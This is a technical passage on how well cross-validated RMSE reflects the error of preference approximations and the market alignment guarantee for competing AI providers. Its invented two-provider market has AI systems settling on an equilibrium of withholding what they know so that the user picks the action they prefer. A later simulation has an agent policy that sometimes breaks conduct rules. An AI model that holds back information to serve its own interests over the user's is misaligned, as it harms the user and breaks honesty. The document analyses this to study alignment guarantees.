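Five-fold cross-validation produces five fitted models, and researchers often fit a sixth to all the data afterwards. *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2004) treats the cross-validated error as an estimate of how well the fitting method performs on average over many possible training sets. It is an unbiased estimate of the expected error after training on n − m observations, where n is the total number of observations and m is the fold size. With five folds, n − m is four fifths of the data.

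Bates and colleagues examined whether cross-validated error also measures how good a researcher's own final model is. For ordinary least squares it does not, provided that the linear model is correct and the noise is normal with constant variance. Given the inputs, the final model's true error depends only on its estimated coefficients, while the cross-validated error depends only on the residuals from the full fit. The coefficients and residuals are statistically independent in this setting, so the two errors are too. A researcher would therefore learn just as much about the final model by cross-validating a second data set with the same inputs and fresh outcomes.

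In simulations with logistic regression, Bates and colleagues found a small positive correlation between the two errors. Their proof does not cover the fits in the market studies. It relies on the fact that, in ordinary least squares, adding a linear function of the inputs to the outcomes leaves the residuals unchanged. This can fail when the weights are not allowed to be negative.

The distinction matters to an AI company that trains a reward model, because the company needs to know about the model it will use. It matters less for the market alignment condition, because nobody in the game uses the weights and the theorem only requires that suitable ones exist. The relevant quantity is the population RMSE of the best weights. The cross-validated figure overstates this on average, but the overstatement shrinks as the number of questions grows.

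Cross-validation also tends to overstate the error of a model refitted to all the data, because the refitted model trains on more data than the model in each round. O'Connell and Speiser (2026) call it conservative for this reason in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*. In one simulation by Bates and colleagues, with 500 inputs and 50 observations, ten-fold cross-validation gave an average squared error of 2.61 when the true average was 2.37. With 100 observations, the figures were 1.61 and 1.54. Using more folds reduces this bias, since each round then trains on more data.

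### How precise the estimate is

The usual interval around a cross-validated error is based on the standard deviation of the n held-out errors divided by √n. This treats the errors as independent, but they are correlated because each observation is test data in one round and training data in all the others.

Bengio and Grandvalet write the variance of the cross-validated error as

σ²/n + (m − 1)ω/n + (n − m)γ/n,

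where σ² is the variance of a single held-out error, ω is the covariance of two errors in the same fold, and γ is the covariance of two errors in different folds. The usual interval includes only the first term.

They prove that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for every distribution. Products of the observed errors have the expected values σ² + μ², ω + μ² and γ + μ², where μ is the mean error. To reproduce the variance, an estimator has to weight these products by 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n. The weights add up to 1, so the estimate contains an extra μ², which would cancel only if they added up to 0. Repeating the cross-validation with new random folds does not help, because every repetition uses the same data.

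The missing terms can be large. Bengio and Grandvalet simulated linear regression with 30 inputs and ten folds. When the data contained outliers, γ contributed about as much to the variance as σ² did, even with 20 observations per fitted parameter.

Bates and colleagues measured how this affects confidence intervals. With 90 observations, 1,000 inputs and a form of logistic regression, intervals that should have missed the true error 10 percent of the time missed it 31 percent of the time. For ordinary least squares with 20 inputs, the usual intervals were unreliable with fewer than about 400 observations.

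They propose a remedy called nested cross-validation:

1. Set one fold aside and run ordinary cross-validation on the rest.
2. Fit the model to the rest as well, and measure its error on the fold set aside.
3. Record the squared gap between the two results, and subtract the part that comes from testing on only one fold.
4. Repeat this for every fold and for many random divisions of the data, then average.

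The average estimates how far a cross-validated error typically lies from the truth. In a further simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 inputs, the method reduced the miss rate from 28 to 13 percent. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) addresses the main drawback, the amount of computation that so many fits require. This is hardly an obstacle for the market studies, because with 200 random divisions into five folds, the method needs 5,000 fits of about ten weights each, which a laptop can do in minutes.

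For *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) tested cross-validation intervals on 2,047 real data sets. Roth ran five-fold cross-validation on half of each data set and measured the model's performance on the other half. Intervals based on the standard deviation of the five folds' scores divided by √5 should have contained the measured performance 95 percent of the time, but did so only 55 percent of the time. Replacing the normal distribution with the wider t-distribution raised the figure to 70 percent. In a second test, leaving out the division by √5 gave about 87 percent.

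Some of this shortfall comes from the design of the test. The withheld half is as large as the half used for cross-validation, so its score has roughly as much sampling error. Even a perfect 95 percent interval for the true performance would contain such a score only about 83 percent of the time. Still, 55 percent is far below 83, which suggests that the most common interval is much too narrow. The tasks were classification problems, so the rates for RMSE may differ.

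Newer theory is more encouraging for least squares. O'Connell and Speiser derive an exact formula for the variance of the cross-validated error, separating an observation's effect as test data from its effect as training data. The usual standard error omits the training effect, but this effect vanishes as the sample grows if researchers fit the model by minimising the same kind of error they report. Least squares with squared error meets this condition, which is consistent with the finding by Bates and colleagues that the usual intervals become adequate at around 400 observations. O'Connell and Speiser also show that the number of folds makes little difference to the variance in large samples.

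An interval's accuracy also depends on the quantity it is meant to cover. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) describes two possible targets, the average error of the models fitted in this run and the expected value of that average over all possible training sets. An interval wide enough for the first may be too narrow for the second.

For a survey, using the number of questions as n is safer than using the number of cells, because the errors for different answers to one question are related. If the squared error has a standard deviation across questions equal to its mean, then with 77 questions the mean squared error has a standard error of 1/√77, or 11 percent of its value. The standard error of the RMSE is about 6 percent of its value, so a rough 95 percent interval extends 11 percent either way. Treating four answers per question as 308 independent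 observations would halve the interval without adding any information.

Collina and colleagues draw the cross-validation standard error as a shaded band around each group's RMSE. The differences of 5 to 20 percent between groups are about as large as the uncertainty in this example. But all the groups answered the same questions, so they share some of the error, which cancels when they are compared. Bates and colleagues cite earlier work showing that comparing two models by cross-validation is in some sense easier than estimating the error of either one. The finding that a fitted mixture beats the best single model is therefore better supported than the value of the mixture's RMSE, on which the guarantee depends.

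### Choosing between models

Kitch and Shah prove how well held-out data work for such comparisons, in their case for choosing the penalty in their preference model. Let Λ be the set of penalties, f̂_λ the function fitted with penalty λ, and N the number of reviews. R is the expected squared difference between a fitted function and the true one, averaged over the distribution P. Up to constant factors, they show that

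R(chosen function) ≤ R(f̂_λ) + log|Λ| / N for every penalty λ in Λ.

Results of this form are called oracle inequalities, because the chosen function does nearly as well as if an oracle had revealed the best penalty. Trying more penalties adds little to the bound. Kitch and Shah use 20 in their experiments, so log|Λ| is about 3, and with 10,000 reviews the last term is 0.0003 times a constant. Noise in the held-out ratings has little effect on which candidate is chosen, since it adds about the same amount to every candidate's error.

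Two further bounds follow from the inequality. If the true preferences are a plain weighted sum, the method's error is at most a constant times log|Λ| times the largest error that non-negative least squares can have for such preferences. If we know only that a better score never lowers the overall rating, the error is at most proportional to N^(−1/d), up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of reviews and d is the number of criteria. This bound requires every combination of scores to have some chance of appearing. With Tripadvisor's six criteria, halving the bound takes roughly 64 times as many reviews.

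Both bounds hold for the least favourable preference function of each kind, so they are worst-case results in one sense, but the error they limit is an average over combinations of scores. The proof assumes independent, normally distributed noise and applies to the function before the final refit on all the training data. Kitch and Shah report that refitting tends only to improve performance in practice.

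### What a new case means

Cross-validation estimates performance on new cases like those held out. Collina and colleagues hold out questions, so their RMSE estimates the error on new questions from the same source, such as another question about gender in the 2017 wave. It gives no direct evidence about the medical or legal questions that people might ask an AI system.

All the answers to a question belong in the same fold because their shares add up to 1 and because their sampling errors are linked, since they come from the same people. In the test of strong market alignment, the sampled combinations of the groups' answers to a question also belong together, and Collina and colleagues evaluated that fit on held-out questions too. Surveys often contain blocks of nearly identical questions. If a block is spread over several folds, each of its held-out questions has very similar questions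 in the training data, so it is better to hold out the whole block together.

Cross-validation that holds out questions can miss problems with the sample of respondents. Suppose the 280 people sampled from a group happen to be older than the group as a whole. Their answers will then be skewed in the same direction on many questions. The fitted weights pick up part of this skew, and the answers to the held-out questions share it, so the weights look better than they are. To check for this, researchers can fit the weights to answers from half the respondents and test them on the other half's answers to held-out questions.

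Collina and colleagues fitted separate weights for each group, so a low RMSE for one religious group does not establish how well the approximation would fit a group they left out. The new group would need its own survey data and fit. Adding a provider cannot raise ε*, because its weight can be zero, but replacing or retraining existing providers can. A result for the older models in OpinionQA therefore does not necessarily hold for their successors.

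Roth measured how much random folds can overstate performance when the data change over time. On 14 data sets with genuine timestamps, random folds gave scores averaging 0.023 higher than tests on later data, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only 57 percent of the data sets showed a positive difference, and it was largest for credit card fraud, where patterns change quickly. On 92 sets of currency prices, which Roth included as a control, the average difference was −0.006.

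The two survey waves in the later market study are more than three years apart but cover different topics, so fitting the weights on one and testing them on the other would not isolate the effect of time. Isolating it would require asking the same groups the same questions in two different years.

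## Why is a small average error not sufficient?

A small RMSE limits how many cells can have large errors, but those few cells may be the ones the user's decisions depend on. If so, the market alignment condition fails in those cells, and competition between providers may not help her. An invented market with two providers shows how this can happen.

### A small RMSE and a bad equilibrium

Suppose a survey covers 200 states with two possible actions in each, a and b, which makes 400 cells. In every state, the user values one action at 1 and the other at 0. Two providers have identical utility functions, which match hers in 199 of the states. In the remaining state, y2, she wants b and both providers want a.

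| Action and state | User's utility | Each provider's utility | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| a in y1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b in y1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a in y2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b in y2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| The other 396 cells | 0 or 1 | Same as the user's | 0 |

Because the providers are identical, all weights that add to 1 produce the same approximation, and the best constant is 0. The mean squared error is 2/400 = 0.005, so the RMSE is about 0.07. Five-fold cross-validation gives the same figure, because four folds have no error and the fold that contains y2 has a mean squared error of 2/80 = 0.025, for an average of 0.005. Anyone who used 0.07 as the ε in the theorem would conclude that the user loses at most 0.14.

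Now suppose that only two of the 200 states occur in the user's real decisions, y1 with probability 0.51 and y2 with probability 0.49. She can't tell which one she is in, but both providers can. In the best-AI selection game, it is an equilibrium for both of them to tell her nothing:

1. Each provider commits to a rule that sends the same message in every state. The two systems are equally uninformative, so it makes no difference which one she selects.
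2. Without information, action a gives her an expected utility of 0.51 and action b gives her 0.49. She picks a.
3. Both providers want a in y1 and in y2, so each gets a utility of 1.
4. Utilities cannot exceed 1, so neither provider can gain by switching to another rule. If one of them revealed the state, she would select it and choose b in y2, and its utility would fall from 1 to 0.51.
5. A perfectly aligned provider would reveal the state. She would then choose correctly every time and get 1.

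She therefore loses 0.49, more than three times the loss that the RMSE seemed to allow. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the best achievable worst-case error in this market is 1. The two residuals in y2 are 1 and −1, and any constant that shrinks one enlarges the other. With ε = 1, the theorem guarantees her only 1 − 2 = −1, which is vacuous.

Honesty would leave the user 0.49 better off and each provider 0.49 worse off. The proof depends only on the outcomes that can occur in equilibrium or under the rule that is best for her: a in y1, a in y2 and b in y2. The approximation is wrong at two of these three cells, and the other 397 cells do not affect what happens to her.

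The market also has a good equilibrium, in which both providers reveal the state. Neither can then change the outcome by going silent, because she would use the other one. But the theorem is meant to cover every equilibrium, and both providers prefer the silent one, where they get 1 instead of 0.51. The turn-taking search in the earlier study would also find the silent equilibrium, because Collina and colleagues started each provider with the rule it would choose if it were alone in the market. Here each provider would start by always recommending a, and neither would have a reason to change.

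Partial disagreement in y2 can cause the same problem. Suppose that in y2 the user values a at 0.4 and b at 0.6, while the providers value a at 0.6 and b at 0.4. The RMSE falls to 0.014, which would suggest a maximum loss of about 0.03. But the providers still want a in both states, so silence is still an equilibrium, and the user loses 0.49 × 0.2, or about 0.10.

Extra providers don't help if they share the flaw, which could happen if their developers trained them on similar data. More survey questions can lower the RMSE without improving the user's outcome. If the original example had 10,000 states instead of 200, agreement everywhere except y2 would lower the RMSE to 0.01, but the user would still get 0.51. With n equally weighted cells, the worst-case error can be up to √n times the RMSE.

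Collina and colleagues trust RMSE more when there are few actions and states, but the original example has only 400 cells, as many as a survey of 100 questions with four answers each. The example is extreme in that the one state with errors comes up in nearly half of the user's decisions. If y2 came up only 5 percent of the time, she would lose only 0.05 from silence.

### How many cells can have large errors

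An RMSE does guarantee something about large errors. Suppose that a share q of the cells, weighted by the evaluation distribution P, have residuals of at least t in absolute value. Those cells alone contribute at least q × t² to the mean squared error, so

q ≤ (RMSE / t)².

This is a form of Chebyshev's inequality. With an RMSE of 0.05, at most (0.05/0.25)² = 4 percent of the cells can have an error of 0.25 or more. The table applies the same formula to other error sizes, for 400 equally weighted cells.

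| Size of error | Largest possible share of cells | Number of cells out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 or more | 25% | 100 |
| 0.25 or more | 4% | 16 |
| 0.50 or more | 1% | 4 |
| 1.00 | 0.25% | 1 |

The true numbers may be far lower. If every residual is exactly 0.05, no cell has an error as large as 0.10. But the market with two providers reaches the limit. Its mean squared error is 0.005, so at most 0.5 percent of its cells, or two out of 400, can have an error of 1, and two cells do.

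The formula requires the true RMSE under P. If an RMSE measured at 0.05 could really be 0.055 because of sampling error, the limit on the probability of errors of 0.25 or more rises from 4 percent to almost 5 percent.

Chebyshev's inequality does not identify which cells have large errors. In a survey of 100 questions with four answers each, the 16 cells could be one answer to each of 16 unrelated questions, or all four answers to four questions about vaccines. In the second case, a clinic that used the approximation only to advise patients about vaccines would encounter large errors in every conversation. The 4 percent limit applies to cells drawn from P, so it may not hold for a user whose questions come from a different distribution. It also may not hold for a system that searches for the option with the highest predicted utility, since such a search tends to find cells whose utility the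 approximation overestimates.

### Averages over people

Researchers often average errors over people as well as cells, so a low average can include people whom the approximation fits badly. In the polling test of their earlier study, Collina and colleagues coded a respondent's utility as 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for the rest. They divided these utilities, and the models' probabilities, by the square root of the number of options, then averaged the squared errors over the 50 respondents.

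For example, suppose 50 people answer a question with four options. Thirty-five choose A, ten choose B, three choose C and two choose D. A mixture of language models gives the answers probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, which match the group's proportions exactly. For a person who chose D, the residuals are 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and −0.96. Their squares add up to 1.455, and dividing by the number of options gives a squared error of 0.364.

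| Answer chosen | People | Largest residual before scaling | Squared error after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 0.30 | 0.034 |
| B | 10 | 0.80 | 0.284 |
| C | 3 | 0.94 | 0.354 |
| D | 2 | 0.96 | 0.364 |

The average squared error is 0.116, which is not close to the error for anyone in the group. It is more than three times the error for people who chose A and less than a third of the error for people who chose D.

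With this coding, a single unusual answer can make the guarantee useless. Suppose a person chose D, but every model gives A at least as much probability as D. Her utility for D is 1 higher than her utility for A, while every non-negative mixture of the models ranks A at least as high as D. The residuals for the two answers therefore differ by at least 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more in absolute value. Adding a constant doesn't help, because it shifts both residuals equally. On the unscaled 0-to-1 range, ε is then at least 0.5 and the permitted loss of 2ε is at least 1. One such question in the survey is enough, so the guarantee is probably useless for many respondents, including some with a low average error.

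Some of this failure comes from the coding. Someone who answers "somewhat agree" probably doesn't consider "strongly agree" worthless, yet the coding gives it the same utility as "strongly disagree". So a large residual may come from a poor approximation or from a crude measure of what the person wants, and the average error doesn't show which.

Lowering the average error can also make some people worse off. If the mixture gave each of the four answers a probability of 0.25, everyone's squared error would be 0.188. Switching to the mixture that matches the group cuts the average by 38 percent, to 0.116, but it raises the error for the 15 people who chose B, C or D, and nearly doubles it for those who chose D. Collina and colleagues fitted separate weights for each respondent, so adding a model could not worsen anyone's fit to the training questions. But when a company trains one reward model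 for all its customers, lowering the average error can worsen the fit for some of them.

In their later study, Collina and colleagues used a group's answer shares as its utilities, so they averaged over people before measuring any error. With this definition, the mixture in the example has zero error on all four answers, and the disagreement of the two people who chose D no longer counts as error. A guarantee based on these utilities protects the group's average preferences. Under these utilities, A is the best action for every member, even though it is worth nothing to the people who chose D if we code their answers individually.

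A mean over groups can hide failures too. Collina and colleagues found that the fitted weights for some religious minorities, such as Mormon and Jewish respondents, relied heavily on specific models. If a provider retrained one of those models, the approximation might become much worse for one group and hardly change for the rest. If eight groups each have an RMSE of 0.05, doubling one group's RMSE raises the mean only to 0.056. The later study's separate results for each group would reveal such a change.

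### A learned policy that is better overall but worse in 20 situations

A policy that learns from people's judgments can also do well on average but badly in particular cases. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, simulate an AI agent that has to choose between completing its task and following a rule of conduct, such as when someone urgently requests a document that the agent should not share.

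The simulation has 144 equally likely situations, one for each combination of 12 levels of task stakes and 12 levels of conduct stakes, both running from 0.25 to 3. In 84 situations, people sometimes reward the agent for completing the task and sometimes for following the rule. In the other 60, where the conduct stakes are 2 or higher, people never reward completing the task, so completing it in those situations is a violation.

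Brennan and colleagues compare two main ways for the agent to decide:

- **The fixed linear policy** completes the task with probability σ(2.18 × task stakes − 2.98 × conduct stakes), where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers chose the two weights to fit people's true reward frequencies as closely as possible.
- **The learned policy** keeps a separate count for each situation. It completes the task with probability (1 + k)/(2 + n), where n is the number of times the situation has come up and k is the number of those times that people rewarded the task.

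They score both policies by growth regret. In their model, copies of the agent multiply if they make the rewarded choice and disappear if they don't. Growth regret measures how much more slowly a population grows than it would if its choices matched people's reward frequencies. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities, averaged over situations.

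After 20,000 rounds, or about 139 visits to each situation, the learned policy had a regret of 0.005 and the fixed linear policy had 0.0735, about 15 times as much. Yet the learned policy was more likely than the fixed linear policy to commit a violation in 20 of the 60 situations where people never reward the task. With task stakes of 0.25 and conduct stakes of 3, the probability of a violation was 0.0069 for the learned policy and 0.0002 for the linear one.

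The difference follows from the two formulas. Where people never reward the task, k stays at zero and the learned policy's violation probability is 1/(2 + n), or about 0.007 after 139 visits, whatever the stakes. The fixed linear policy's probability varies with the stakes. It is about 0.64 when the task stakes are 3 and the conduct stakes are 2, and it drops below 0.007 only in the 20 of 60 situations that combine low task stakes with high conduct stakes.

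In each of the 20 situations, the learned policy is therefore worse by less than one percentage point, while elsewhere it can be better by more than 60 points. For many purposes, the policy with the better average is the right choice. The average can mislead if a single violation is very harmful, and Brennan and colleagues also consider deployments that end as soon as any copy of the agent commits one. If 100 copies independently face the situation with task stakes of 0.25 and conduct stakes of 3, the chance of at least one violation is about 50 percent under the learned policy and 2 percent under the fixed linear policy.

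The count of 20 comes from one of 200 simulated runs, though that run's regret was close to the average. The learned policy is a counting rule, not a language model, and growth regret differs from RMSE. The fixed linear policy also had an advantage, because the researchers fitted it to the true frequencies, while the learned policy had only a limited number of observations. The learned policy's errors in these situations shrink slowly with experience. To match the fixed linear policy in the situation with stakes of 0.25 and 3, it would need roughly 4,400 visits instead of 139.

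The researchers also made situations with high conduct stakes rarer and refitted the fixed linear policy. Its average regret fell from 0.0735 to 0.039, but with task stakes of 3 and conduct stakes of 2.5, its violation probability rose from about 0.29 to 0.45. Refitting had made the policy less accurate in situations that now counted for less in the average.

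## When does a small average error force the worst-case error to be small?

An RMSE limits the worst-case error only when combined with another fact, such as a small number of cells or a residual that changes gradually. The market with two providers, for example, had an RMSE of 0.07 but a worst-case error of 1. Throughout this section, we assume one fixed approximation with a true RMSE of 0.05, free of sampling error. If its weights are allowed, any upper limit on its worst-case error is also an upper limit on ε*.

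### A small number of cells

Let M be the worst-case error, and let there be N equally likely cells. The squared residuals add up to N × RMSE². M² is one of the terms in that sum, and no term is negative, so M² ≤ N × RMSE² and

M ≤ √N × RMSE.

The largest error equals the limit when a single cell has all the error. With 400 cells and an RMSE of 0.05, the limit is 20 × 0.05 = 1.0, which is uninformative because utilities between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1. A limit of 0.1 would require an RMSE of 0.005.

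If the cells are not equally likely, let p_min be the smallest probability that P gives to any cell. The worst cell contributes at least p_min × M² to the mean squared error, so

M ≤ RMSE / √p_min.

If the rarest cell has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the limit is 100 × 0.05 = 5. If P gives some cell a probability of zero, there is no limit. The number 1/p_min is also the highest possible value of the coverage coefficient, which compares how often cells occur in use with how often they occur in the evaluation.

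Survey data allow a slightly better limit. A group's shares for the answers to a question add up to 1, and so do a model's probabilities. If every question has A answers, the residuals for a question therefore have the same total at every question, and least squares with a free constant makes that total zero. A residual of M at one answer then forces the other residuals at that question to add up to −M. Their squares add up to at least M²/(A − 1), so with Q questions

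M ≤ √(Q(A − 1)) × RMSE.

For 100 questions with four answers each, this lowers the limit from 1.0 to 0.87.

### Are the survey spaces modest enough?

In their later study, Collina and colleagues argue that RMSE can be a good proxy because their action and state spaces are modest in size. The number of answers varies by question. Santurkar and colleagues' sample question for the 2017 wave, on how society sees manly men, has three answers besides refusal, and their sample question for the 2021 wave, on limiting the number of Chinese students, has four. The table is based on the assumption that every question in a wave has as many answers as its sample question.

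| | 2017 wave | 2021 wave |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 77 | 104 |
| Answers per question | 3 | 4 |
| Cells | 231 | 416 |
| Limit on worst-case error from the number of cells | 0.76 | 1.02 |
| Limit when each question's residuals add up to zero | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| RMSE needed for a limit of 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.006 |

The market theorem for personalised systems allows a loss of up to twice the worst-case error. Even with the better limits in the table, the loss could therefore exceed 1, so an RMSE of 0.05 gives the user no guarantee. If every question in the 2017 wave had only two answers, the limit would be 0.44 and the permitted loss 0.88. An RMSE small enough to help would also be hard to confirm, because sampling noise in the shares of a group of 280 people adds about 0.03.

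Strong market alignment has far more cells, because each one combines a question with an answer for every group. Five groups and four answers give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations per question, or 106,496 cells over the 104 questions, and the limit is about 16. The twelve religious categories that Santurkar and colleagues list would give about 1.7 billion cells. These cells are not equally likely either, because the researchers drew each group's answer according to that group's shares. If five groups each give some answer a share of 3 percent, the cell in which all five choose it has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion, and the limit from p_min is above 3,000.

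So the size of these spaces does not prove that RMSE is a good proxy, though it may still be one if the errors are spread evenly. If the residuals behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, the largest of 416 is typically about 3.1 times the RMSE, or 0.16, and the permitted loss is a little over 0.3. If they are spread uniformly between two extremes, the largest is about 1.7 times the RMSE, or 0.09. A researcher who relies on either pattern should therefore multiply the RMSE by two or three before using it as ε.

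If the errors are normally distributed, the number of cells has little effect on the ratio of the largest error to the RMSE. With 106,496 cells, the largest error would typically be 4.5 times the RMSE, or 0.23. In the market with two providers, the errors were concentrated, and the worst-case error was 14 times the RMSE with only 400 cells. Evidence that the errors are evenly spread would therefore support the proxy much better than the number of cells does. The modest differences in RMSE between groups in the later study don't show that the errors are evenly spread, because a few questions could still account for most of the error within each group.

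### Residuals that change gradually

Some preferences concern quantities that vary continuously, such as the share of a city budget that goes to parks. If the residual can't change quickly with such a quantity, a large error at one point implies fairly large errors nearby, which raise the RMSE.

Suppose the quantity runs from 0 to 1, P is uniform, and the residual changes by at most 1 per unit (a Lipschitz condition with constant 1).

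1. Let the largest residual be M, at some point x₀.
2. At a distance t from x₀, the residual is still at least M − t in absolute value.
3. The squared error that this forces is smallest if x₀ is at an end of the interval, because then there are neighbouring points on only one side. It is the integral of (M − t)² from t = 0 to t = M, which equals M³/3.
4. So M³/3 ≤ RMSE², which gives M ≤ (3 × 0.0025)^(1/3), or about 0.20.

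If x₀ lies well inside the interval, it has neighbours on both sides, so the limit falls to about 0.16. If the residual can change by up to L per unit, the limit is (3L × RMSE²)^(1/3), which is 0.33 for L = 5.

The same argument works in d dimensions, but more weakly. A peak of height M extends a distance of M/L, so it fills a volume proportional to (M/L)^d and adds an amount proportional to M² × (M/L)^d to the mean squared error. For a peak in the corner of a cube with sides of length 1, the exact result is

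M ≤ (c_d × L^d × RMSE²)^(1/(d+2)), where c_d = (d + 1)(d + 2) × 2^(d−1) / α(d)

and α(d) is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The formula holds as long as the limit it gives is no larger than L. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust*, prove a version for curved spaces in which the RMSE has the same exponent, 2/(d + 2).

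| Dimensions | Exponent of the RMSE | Limit for an RMSE of 0.05 (L = 1) | RMSE needed for a limit of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 0.20 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.37 | 0.0036 |
| 3 | 2/5 | 0.54 | 0.0007 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 0.70 | 0.00014 |
| 6 | 1/4 | 0.98 | 0.000005 |

With six dimensions, one for each criterion in the Tripadvisor hotel reviews, the limit on the worst-case error is practically useless. To halve it, the RMSE would have to fall by a factor of 16, compared with 2.8 in one dimension.

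When the residual is smoother, the bound on the worst-case error shrinks faster as the average error falls. A theorem in *On the Approximation of Kernel functions* (2024) bounds a function's largest value by a constant times its average size to the power 1 − 3/s, where a higher s requires a smoother function. The exponent is 0.5 for s = 6 and 0.9 for s = 30, so for very smooth functions the bound shrinks almost as fast as the RMSE. The constant also depends on the function's size in a norm that penalises roughness, so using the bound requires knowing that size.

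Nakano (2026), in *Convergence of kernel and neural-network methods for Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations on unbounded domains*, uses smoothness to solve the same problem in another field. These equations describe the best way to steer a partly random system. Approximate solvers, including neural networks, minimise the average squared violation of the equation at sampled points, but the theorems about accuracy need the violation to be small at every point. Nakano restricts the solver to candidate solutions with bounded derivatives, which limits how quickly the violation can change. The proof first uses the violation at the sampled points to bound the average over the whole region, with an allowance for the gaps between grid points or for the number of random samples. It then uses that average to bound the maximum, with an inequality like the one above.

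Nakano can control the violation because the equation is known and the researcher chooses the candidate. In preference learning, the residual also contains the person's true utility, which no training method can make smooth. If the approximation changes by at most L₁ per unit and the true utility by at most L₂, the residual can change by up to L₁ + L₂ per unit, and bounding L₂ requires knowledge of the person. For example, a traveller's utility might fall gradually as she arrives later at the station, then drop sharply when her train leaves. For surveys, it is also unclear how to define the distance between two questions.

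L₁ can be hard to establish too. Finlay and colleagues estimated Lipschitz constants for neural networks that classify images. The largest slope they found over a set of test images was usually close to 1 and never above 14. A provable limit, which multiplies the sizes of the network's layers, gave values between 10¹² and 10²³. In one dimension, L = 14 would limit the worst-case error to 0.47, while L = 10¹² gives no useful limit. But the lower estimate is a maximum over a sample, and Finlay and colleagues warn that estimating the constant from the training data in this way can greatly understate it. The worst-case error could therefore exceed 0.47.

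### Residuals built from a few functions

Suppose a user's utility is a weighted sum of the providers' utilities plus a constant, but a researcher has estimated the weights and the constant imperfectly. The residual is then a weighted sum of the same functions, with the estimation errors as its coefficients. With nine language models and a constant, ten coefficients determine the residual at every cell. The residual can be large at one cell and zero everywhere else only if some weighted sum of the ten functions has that shape.

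To turn this into a limit, let n be the number of functions and replace them with n others, b₁, …, bₙ, that generate the same combinations. Choose these so that each has a mean square of 1 under P and the product of any two averages zero. The residual can then be written as

e(x) = c₁b₁(x) + … + cₙbₙ(x),

and its mean squared error is c₁² + … + cₙ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|e(x)| ≤ RMSE × √K(x), where K(x) = b₁(x)² + … + bₙ(x)².

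Adcock (2024), in *Optimal sampling for least-squares approximation*, calls K the Christoffel function, though other authors use this name for 1/K. When there are N equally likely cells, statisticians call K(x)/N the leverage of cell x, which measures how strongly the observation there affects its own fitted value. A Nikolskii-type inequality limits the maximum error to a constant times the RMSE. Krieg, Pozharska and colleagues (2024) show in *Sampling projections in the uniform norm* that the smallest possible constant is the square root of the largest value of K.

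Each bₖ² averages 1, so K averages n and its largest value is at least n. For ten functions the constant is therefore at least √10, or about 3.2, and an RMSE of 0.05 limits the worst-case error to 0.16 at best. High leverage raises this limit. With 400 cells the average leverage is 10/400 = 0.025. If one cell has a leverage of 0.1, the limit is √(400 × 0.1) × 0.05 = 0.32. If one has a leverage of 1, the limit is 1.0, the same limit that counting cells gives.

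Straight lines on the interval from 0 to 1 are a simple example, with n = 2. Under a uniform P, K(x) = 1 + 12(x − 1/2)², which is 4 at both ends, so the limit is √4 × 0.05 = 0.10. If P instead puts half of its probability on each end, K is 2 there and lower in between, so the limit falls to √2 × 0.05, or about 0.07. An error in the slope has its largest effect at the ends, so sampling the ends more often detects it better.

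The constant can be large even with few functions. According to *A survey of sampling discretization of integral and uniform norms* (2026), the constant for polynomials grows in proportion to n, not √n. For polynomials with ten coefficients and a uniform P, it is exactly 10, so the limit is 0.5. K is again highest at the ends of the interval.

A researcher who can choose P can avoid this. Krieg and colleagues build on a result of Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz, which shows that, for every set of combinations of n functions, some distribution brings the constant down to √n, or arbitrarily close to it. At most n² + 1 cells need a positive probability, or 101 for ten functions. Krieg and colleagues also prove that 2n equally weighted cells are enough if the constant can be 58 times larger. For ten functions, that means checking only 20 cells, but the bound on the worst-case error becomes 183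 times the RMSE, which is far too large for utilities between 0 and 1.

K depends only on P and the functions in the fit, so a researcher can compute it from the providers' utilities before asking the user anything. *Refinement-based Christoffel sampling for least squares approximation in non-orthogonal bases* (2025) points out that calculating leverage exactly takes as much computation as solving the least squares problem, but this is trivial with ten functions and a few hundred cells. K can also guide the choice of data. Adcock recommends sampling cells in proportion to P × K, which needs a number of observations roughly proportional to n log n, whereas sampling from P alone can require arbitrarily many.

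### The part of the utility that no mixture can reproduce

The leverage limit assumes that the whole residual is a combination of the functions in the fit, but usually no such combination fully reproduces a person's utility. In the market with two providers, for example, the fit has two functions, the providers' shared utility and a constant. In every state that utility is 1 for one action and 0 for the other, so K equals 2 at all 400 cells. With an RMSE of 0.07, the leverage limit would be √2 × 0.07 = 0.10. The actual worst-case error is 1, because no weighted version of the providers' utility matches the user's preference for b in y2.

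Least squares splits the error into two parts. The first is the residual left by the best weights. If the weights can take either sign, this residual has no component in the span of the functions used in the fit. Leverage limits only the second part, which comes from errors in the estimated weights.

In the survey example, estimating ten numbers from 62 questions raised the expected squared error by a factor of about 1.2. If the resulting RMSE is 0.05, errors in the weights account for roughly 0.02 and the part outside the span for roughly 0.046 (their squares add up to the square of the RMSE). With the most favourable P, the errors in the weights contribute at most 0.065 to the worst-case error. For the part outside the span, the only limit available is the one from the number of cells, which is close to 1.

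Krieg and colleagues give an inequality that includes the part outside the span. With their best distribution for ten functions, the worst-case error of a least squares fit is at most 1 + √10 (about 4.2) times the smallest worst-case error that any combination of the functions can reach. If some combination is within 0.1 of the target everywhere, the fit is within 0.42. But this bound depends on a worst-case error, so a researcher who knows only the RMSE can't use it.

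The market alignment condition requires only that suitable weights exist, so only the part outside the span matters for it. If the user's utility were exactly an allowed mixture, ε* would be zero no matter how badly the researcher had estimated the weights.

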